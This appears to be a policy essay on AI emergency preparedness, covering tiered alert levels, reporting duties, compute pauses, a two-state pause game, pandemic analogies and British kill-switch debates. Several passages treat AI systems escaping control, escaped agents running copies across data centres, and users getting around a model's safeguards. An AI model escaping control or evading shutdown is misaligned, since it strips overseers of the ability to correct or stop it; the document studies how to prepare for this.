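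In Canada, the proposals come from non-profits. AIGS Canada (2025) wants the country to lead a global response and to prepare for effects such as AI-powered attacks on infrastructure, job losses and losing access to foreign computing. Losing that access looked more pressing after the June withdrawal. The Future Society recommended in March 2026 that a federal consultation on emergency preparedness should cover AI agents. Canada does not appear to have adopted an AI emergency plan based on either proposal.

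The most detailed American proposal, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), works through three scenarios: an AI system that escapes control, a foreign actor that steals model weights, and users who get around a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first, some employees realise that their company's system has become dangerous but don't know whom in government to tell. The paper therefore recommends a hotline with staff trained to recognise AI emergencies, regular interviews with developers' employees, and inspectors inside companies. It also calls for an AI emergency preparedness unit, plans with defined triggers, and regular drills. At the time, the government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risks.

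The United States has adopted a much narrower plan. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, held two exercises on AI security incidents with companies in 2024, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents. Companies take part voluntarily. The playbook is for cybersecurity, so it has the limits that the Australian critics describe. The confusion over Fable 5 also suggests that nobody had practised a shutdown order with Anthropic.

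### Tools for use across borders

National plans leave open how governments would work together. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, recommends preparing international agreements that governments can adopt quickly when a crisis changes the politics. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which reduces the use of certain greenhouse gases. American officials had a full draft ready years before other governments were willing to agree.

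Such a draft should fix the scope and main obligations but leave other parts interchangeable, so that governments can fit them to the crisis. It should also use existing means of enforcement where possible.

The paper comes closer to automatic activation in its recommendations for national law. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have contingency powers that are "automatically activated" when predefined conditions occur, subject to the courts and strict transparency. These powers would let governments request data rapidly, temporarily restrict operations and open international crisis channels. An international declaration could be one of the conditions, although the paper does not propose that. It would be better to activate only the data requests and crisis channels automatically, as the model clause does.

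Chatham House's other proposed tools rely mostly on relationships formed before an emergency. Governments would set up emergency lines like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. National AI institutes would get formal crisis roles, with staff working close to political leaders. Teams of experts from allied countries would help diagnose and contain an incident, much as the WHO sends medical teams to an outbreak. In the paper's account of the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, contacts between technical experts worked outside the constraints of ordinary diplomacy, which supports this approach. The main difficulty is that teams of allies would probably exclude China, and possibly the country where the system is running.

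The Future Society makes a similar case but puts more emphasis on incidents below the level of a crisis. Its May 2026 report proposes a six-pillar infrastructure distributed among countries, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026). This would let governments, international bodies and frontier developers detect and respond to incidents together. The Future Society's wider programme calls for common reporting, secure information sharing, early warnings and a coordinated response.

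In December 2025 The Future Society also brought together 36 experts from 12 countries, including staff of frontier AI companies and national AI institutes. Its *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) sums up one of their concerns in the heading "Response capacity exists on paper only". Investigators often can't tell which AI system was involved in an incident, how someone had modified it or where else it is running. Confidentiality clauses can stop a developer and its business customers from seeing each other's data. The experts also pointed out that an incident report helps only if the regulator has the expertise to understand it and the authority to act. They left open whether a disclosure should have automatic regulatory consequences or only add to the evidence.

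These ideas gained notable support in a private discussion but were not agreed findings. Still, they show why a contact list needs to include the companies that adapt and host models, because the original developer may not know where its model is running.

### What exercises can find

No exercise with published results seems to have tested a full national plan for an AI emergency. CISA's two exercises informed a playbook for sharing information, which is much easier than withdrawing a model that hospitals use. Chatham House has run scenario exercises and found that they led participants to consider the wider consequences of their choices. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether a company could carry out an order within an hour.

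Britain's pandemic planning is a better indication of what to expect. In October 2016, officials practised their response to a severe influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. The exercise showed that the country's plans and capabilities were insufficient, and led to 22 recommendations. By June 2020, several months into the COVID-19 pandemic, the government had fully carried out only eight.

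One of the follow-up tasks did prove useful. Officials drafted a pandemic influenza bill that became the basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020, which Parliament passed in six days. However, the main lockdown rules came from a 1984 public health law, because planners preparing for influenza had not expected to close most of the country. A ready-made draft can save weeks, but only for measures its drafters anticipated. This supports Chatham House's advice to prepare interchangeable parts.

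An AI exercise should use more than one scenario. The post *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world in July 2024. One scenario could test a similar outage, caused by the government withdrawing a widely used model. Another could begin with an unidentified agent, as in July 2026, and give each participant only the information it would have in a real emergency. Officials should also hold some exercises at night without notice, because scheduled exercises don't test the duty rota.

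### An example with three levels

The table below is illustrative. No government has adopted it, and its deadlines are judgments. It builds on the model clause and the reporting timetable. It assumes that the declaring body can issue an alert as well as a declaration, and can state that nobody has confirmed control of the system.

| | Alert | Declared emergency | Declared emergency with loss of control |
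|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports** | The regulator asks developers to keep their logs and search them for the signs in the alert. They may refuse. | Developers must name a contact and stop deleting logs within 1 hour, report on a log search within 6 hours, and report similar near misses within 24 hours. | The same duties apply. Developers and cloud companies must also report every 4 hours where the system or its copies may be running. |
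| **Restrictions** | None. Hospitals and banks check that they can switch to another model. | None start automatically. The minister must decide within 12 hours whether to restrict a named model. | None start automatically. The minister must decide within 2 hours whether to disconnect the system, and whether to pause training at the developer responsible or more widely. |
| **Contacts** | The national AI institute, developers' duty officers and regulators abroad | Also the minister and deputies, the duty judge, and essential services that use the model | Also cloud companies, data centres, network companies, the grid operator and every government where copies may be running |

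The model clause lets the minister act but does not require a decision, so the minister's deadlines go beyond it. Under the deadlines, the minister does not have to impose anything but must record a reason for waiting. The act would also need a separate provision for the four-hourly reports.

The measures in the first column are the weakest because companies may refuse them. Even so, an alert about OpenAI's agents in early July would have given the regulator a contact at OpenAI when Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A legislature that wanted stronger measures could make the search compulsory at the alert level.

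Officials should be able to start at any level. An emergency could begin at the third level, and officials who felt obliged to go through the first two would waste the most important hours. The minister should also be able to use a lower level than the declaration indicates if the system isn't believed to be running in the country, but the reporting duty should stay in place in case that belief is wrong.

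Governments would have to decide how much of the playbook to publish. Companies and the public need to know the levels, the duties and who can sign an order. Phone numbers and the technical details of a shutdown should stay secret and offline, because an attacker or an escaped AI agent could use them to send false instructions or prepare for real ones.

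## Whether linked laws would make states act together

Supporters expect linked national laws to let several states act at once, because each has already passed its law, and to let each state trust the others to act. States with such laws would probably act faster. In the compute-pause timeline, a prepared country stopped training in 10 hours with a pre-delegated power and in 56 hours without one. Trust is harder to create, because a law binds only the state that passed it, and that state can repeal it.

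### Two states deciding whether to pause

Suppose two states, A and B, host all the world's large AI training runs. An international body declares an emergency, and each state must decide whether to order a pause without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented. A higher number means a better outcome for that state.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
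| **A continues** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both states do best if both pause, because they contain the danger and neither falls behind. A state that pauses alone does worst, because it bears the losses from pausing while the danger continues.

Let *q* be the probability, in A's judgment, that B will pause. If A pauses, it can expect 4*q*. If it continues, it can expect 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Pausing is therefore better when

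4*q* > 2 + *q*, which means *q* > 2/3.

If A thinks B is 50% likely to pause, A will continue, because it expects 2.5 from continuing and only 2 from pausing. If B then passes a binding law and A's estimate rises to 80%, A will pause, because it now expects 3.2 from pausing and 2.8 from continuing. B makes the same calculation about A. Greater confidence that the other will pause is enough to change each government's choice, even if it cares no more about the other than before.

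The result changes if continuing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because a government values a few weeks' lead in AI more than the added safety. A then expects 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*, from continuing, which is more than the 4*q* it expects from pausing, even if B is certain to pause. B's law therefore no longer gives A a reason to pause, and each state has a reason to repeal its own law, delay the order or ignore developers who keep training.

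Which number is more accurate probably depends on the emergency. If escaped agents were damaging hospitals in both countries, the governments would value containing them more than a lead in AI. If one government thought the declaration exaggerated the danger, it would be much more tempted to continue. The governments could also see the emergency differently, and then A might trust a law that B was about to abandon.

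A penalty for continuing alone could restore the first result. If the penalty were 2 in lost trade, the temptation would fall from 5 back to 3. A purely domestic duty to pause does not punish other states, but linked laws could, for instance by closing each member's market to models trained in breach of a pause.

A state is also more likely to pause if it can end its pause quickly when others don't join. Suppose A could discover within two days that B was still training, and then resume its own. A's result from pausing alone might be 1.5 instead of 0. In the original example, pausing would then pay when 1.5 + 2.5*q* > 2 + *q*, so A would only need to think B more than one-third likely to pause. But A would have to know what was happening in B's data centres. In the earlier timeline, verification took a day even for a prepared government inspecting sites on its own territory, and A would have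 much less access abroad.

Adding states makes the problem harder. If state A needs five other states to pause and thinks each is independently 90% likely to do so, the chance that all five will is 59%, below two-thirds. To reach two-thirds, each would have to be just over 92% likely to pause. That requirement is too strict if a pause by four of the five would still bring most of the benefit.

The model clause gives other states less confidence than an automatic pause would, because it leaves the decision to a minister. Trust matters most for a pause, but a pause is also the measure with the weakest case for automatic activation. Ministers in two states could partly address this by publishing matching orders that take effect at the same hour, each of which lapses if the other is withdrawn.

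### After the alarm in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best recent test of whether an international emergency declaration makes governments act together. The WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a public health emergency of international concern on 30 January 2020. When he first called the outbreak a pandemic 41 days later, on 11 March, the WHO had counted more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries, and he complained of "alarming levels of inaction".

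In its May 2021 report, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, called February 2020 a lost month. It found that most governments did not respond with urgent measures to the WHO's declaration of an international public health emergency, and that too many chose to wait and see. The panel recommended that the WHO publish guidance on the day of any future declaration, setting out what countries should do and who should do it. A linked national law would settle part of that beforehand.

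Once governments did act, they acted at almost the same time. UNESCO, the UN's education agency, counted 13 countries with nationwide school closures on 4 March 2020 and 107 on 18 March. The World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March, but it is hard to say how much this contributed to the closures, because Italy had announced a national lockdown two days earlier and cases were rising quickly in many countries.

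Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) looked more closely at the timing, using the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker's daily record of government measures. Almost 80% of OECD countries adopted the measures in the study within the same two weeks in March, and what other countries had done strongly influenced their decisions. This fits the two-state example fairly well, because governments that had hesitated for weeks acted once they saw others act. If linked laws had made even a few countries act in early February, others might have followed sooner.

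The response to COVID-19 in 2020 is limited evidence of whether linked laws would make states act together. Few national laws referred to a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), so 2020 mostly tested how states respond to a warning with no legal consequences. Switzerland's law did refer to one, but its government still waited until the disease had arrived. A joint compute pause would also be harder to achieve than lockdowns in many countries, because closing schools protects a country's own population even if its neighbours do nothing, whereas a country that pauses AI training alone may protect nobody.

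In early 2020, Health Policy Watch's *Laws Governing Global Health Emergencies Need Reform, Experts Say* quoted a *Lancet* commission's finding that "incomplete state compliance" had been a persistent problem under the International Health Regulations (IHR). Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel and co-author of the commission's report, said the rules rest on the assumption that governments will be transparent and act in good faith and solidarity. He added that major crises are political events, in which governments do not simply follow the epidemiological evidence. An automatic reporting duty depends much less on such goodwill than a compute pause that a minister has to order.

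### Travel bans and the reason to report late

Many governments did respond quickly to the PHEIC in one respect, by restricting travel. The WHO advised against this on 30 January. The next day, the United States announced that it would bar most foreign nationals who had recently been in China, and Australia followed on 1 February. By 27 February, 38 countries had told the WHO about measures that significantly interfered with international traffic.

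Rhymer and Speare found that during the West African Ebola epidemic, 58 of the 187 countries they could assess went well beyond the WHO's travel advice, including 43 that barred foreign visitors who had recently been in the worst-affected countries. An alarm can thus lead governments to act at the same time without coordinating, because each protects itself in a way that harms the country that raised the alarm.

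In November 2021, South African scientists identified the Omicron variant and promptly reported it. Within about a day, Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries, and many other governments imposed bans too. South Africa's foreign ministry said this amounted to punishing the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. The next government to find a worrying variant might reasonably decide to run more tests before reporting it. It is hard to measure how often fear of bans has delayed a report, since few governments would admit to it.

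AI developers and their home governments could withhold reports of dangerous models to avoid restrictions, just as a country might hide an outbreak to avoid a travel ban. A report about a way around Fable 5's safeguards led to the model's withdrawal for 19 days. If 30 countries had laws that automatically restricted any model named in a declaration, an honest report could harm a developer much more.

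This is another reason to let only reporting duties begin automatically, since they apply to every developer rather than singling out the one that came forward. Regulators could restore an AI model sooner if its developer reported the fault promptly, and fine developers that hide faults. Neither measure would entirely remove developers' fear of coming forward. The model clause also leaves each state's existing domestic powers in place, so it can't stop a frightened government from going further than the declaration justifies.

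### Moving users and computing elsewhere

A restriction in one country may move the activity to another. Britain debated this in 2026, when members of both houses of Parliament tried to add emergency shutdown powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

*“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), a House of Commons amendment, proposed regulations that could let a minister shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report the reasons to Parliament within seven days. Data-centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and take part in regular exercises. The High Court could cancel the government's requirements or order compensation. The amendment's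 eleven other sponsors were Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs and one independent.

The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026).

The UK government rejected the call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). A spokesperson told the BBC that a block in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing the models elsewhere, according to the extract in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The refusal did not stop the amendments in Parliament, but it made them unlikely to become law. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher,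 also thought an emergency block would do little, because Britain would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US".

The government was right that a British block cannot control what happens abroad, but there are other reasons to want a shutdown power. If a model gave dangerous instructions to British hospitals, cutting off their access would protect patients even if the model kept running in Texas. The proposals also covered data centres, and an escaped agent might be running in a British one. Kokotajlo's objection is about a much more extreme danger, against which few national measures would help.

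The government's amendments to the same bill suggest that it accepted some of this. Its amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let a minister order providers of essential services to stop using or disable a supplier's products if the products posed a risk to national security. The supplier could be abroad, and the minister could keep the order secret. The wording doesn't single out AI but is broad enough to cover an AI service. A week before the refusal, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. So the government seems to have objected more to a general off switch than to restrictions as such.

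The British objection also partly supports linked laws. If a block fails because the model remains available elsewhere, blocks in 30 countries should achieve more than a block in one. How much more depends on what people can move to countries without a block, and how quickly they can move it.

Users can move in minutes, mostly by switching to another model. The June withdrawal of Fable 5 showed the problem with restricting one model when others have similar abilities. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. A declaration should therefore state whether the danger comes from one model or from an ability that several models share.

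A large training run is much harder to move. A developer can copy a half-trained model abroad fairly quickly, but it would also need tens of thousands of idle chips there, and demand for AI computing already exceeds supply. Few developers could arrange that during a seven-day pause. The greater risk is that developers reserve capacity abroad in advance, or start copying models as soon as they hear a declaration is likely. Burci described a similar problem with lockdowns, which can cause people to flee an affected area and spread the disease. A pause order should therefore forbid developers from moving paused work abroad, although officials would struggle to detect a quick transfer.

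Over several years, companies might also build their data centres in countries without a pause law. The expected loss of time looks too small to justify this on its own. One seven-day pause in five years is about 0.4% of a data centre's operating time, and even the model clause's maximum of 28 days is about 1.5%. Electricity prices and planning delays probably matter more. But investors may not believe that a government will keep to its limits, and a company close to releasing a major model would care a great deal about losing a week at that point. Compensating companies that did not contribute to the emergency would make staying more attractive.

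### Pressure on the declaring body

The WHO's record supports the worry that heavy consequences would make a declaring body hesitate, because its officials have hesitated even when the legal consequences were small. Médecins Sans Frontières warned in June 2014 that Ebola was out of control in West Africa, but the WHO did not declare a PHEIC until 8 August. In emails that the Associated Press later obtained, senior WHO staff worried in June that a declaration could anger the affected governments, hurt their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca.

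Five years later, Ebola spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to Uganda. The Emergency Committee met in June 2019 and, for the third time during that outbreak, advised against declaring a PHEIC. Its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said a declaration had potentially a lot to lose and nothing really to gain, because other countries might restrict travel and trade. The WHO declared the emergency a month later. Linked laws would give such a committee more reason to declare an emergency, since a declaration would start useful reports, but they would also make a wrong decision more harmful.

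The added hesitation could easily cancel out the time that automatic activation saves. In the compute-pause timeline, automatic activation saved at most six hours if the minister was willing to act. If it also made the declaring body wait one more day for evidence, the pause would start at least 18 hours later than under a conditional law with a willing minister. The pause would still start sooner than under a conditional law with a minister who hesitated for three days.

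Linked laws would also make lobbying more worthwhile, because a developer that wanted to keep its model available in 30 countries could try to persuade one committee instead of 30 governments. A rival might press for a declaration, and the developer's home government could threaten to withhold money or information. The accusations over the 2009 vaccine contracts show how badly suspicion of improper influence can damage an international body, even when a later review finds no wrongdoing.

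The most reliable protection is to give the declaration lighter legal consequences. Many companies would fight a declaration that would close their largest data centres, but few would spend much to avoid having to search their logs.

It can also help to give the declaring body a deadline for answering each question in its criteria, and to have it publish its members' financial interests and their contacts with companies and governments. Giving the final decision to one official makes it harder for a divided committee to prevent action. In July 2022, nine members of the WHO's mpox committee opposed declaring a public health emergency of international concern and six supported it, and the WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. The disadvantage of a single decision-maker is that lobbyists have only one person to persuade.

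### A group without the United States and China

The states that host most frontier developers may never join. The United States and China did not sign Finland's Call for Control when it opened, and neither did Britain, France, Japan or India (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). That week, however, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

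Without the United States and China, a group could do very little about frontier training. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset of AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The dataset covers only part of the world's capacity, and the shares will have changed since. Still, the group in the two-state example would be pausing alone, and if everyone else has roughly a tenth of the computing performance, even a pause in all the remaining countries would barely slow the largest developers.

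Reporting is much more promising, because a company that sells its services in the group's countries has a reason to follow their rules. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign developers of general-purpose models. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause the British government tabled in October that could have a similar reach. If an energy company or a data centre depended on a foreign model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, and the government could inspect it and require tests. Smith objects to the breadth of the power and the lack of time to debate it, but the same approach could support an emergency reporting duty. Under such a duty, a group of importing countries could have required OpenAI to search its logs on 16 July, provided the duty also covered systems the company was still testing internally.

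This leverage has limits, because importing countries also need the models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Linking the laws has an advantage over letting each country make its own demands, because a developer that disliked the reporting duty could leave a small market but would be much less likely to leave 30 countries and the EU at once.

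The group could also protect its own territory. If its members blocked a faulty model on the same day, their hospitals and banks would not have to wait for American officials to act. Members could also disconnect copies of an escaped system running in data centres on their soil, including those owned by American cloud companies. This would leave the system fewer places to run and defenders fewer places to search, though it would not end the emergency if other copies were running in Virginia.

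Some members influence the supply of chips. The German Marshall Fund points out that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are crucial to making them, from chip design to the advanced machines that print circuits. Germany and the Netherlands signed the Call for Control. Withholding machines or parts would have no effect in an emergency lasting a week, because the chips already in data centres would keep working. It could penalise a state that repeatedly ignored declarations, but the United States or China would probably retaliate, and the countries withholding them would lose valuable exports.

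Even sharing reports within the group would take some legal work. The British government wants to restrict international information sharing under its cyber bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. That would exclude Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which have endorsed the Call for Control, but include the United States, which has not. If Britain joined such a group, it would need an exception for emergency reports, or the declaring body might have to judge an incident without those reports.

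A treaty can start small and grow. The Montreal Protocol began with 24 countries and the European Community in 1987, and now almost every state belongs. Members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that these trade restrictions made joining the better choice once enough others had joined. However, the United States was a member from the start and had pressed for the treaty, so the protocol is weak evidence that a group could succeed without the largest producers.

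The protocol also protected states from acting alone, because it could not take effect until at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. National AI laws could set a similar threshold for compute pauses. Governments could use reporting duties and access restrictions immediately, but they could pause large-scale computing in response to a declaration only once countries with, say, two-thirds of the world's frontier computing had passed matching laws. On Epoch AI's figures, that threshold could not be met without the United States.
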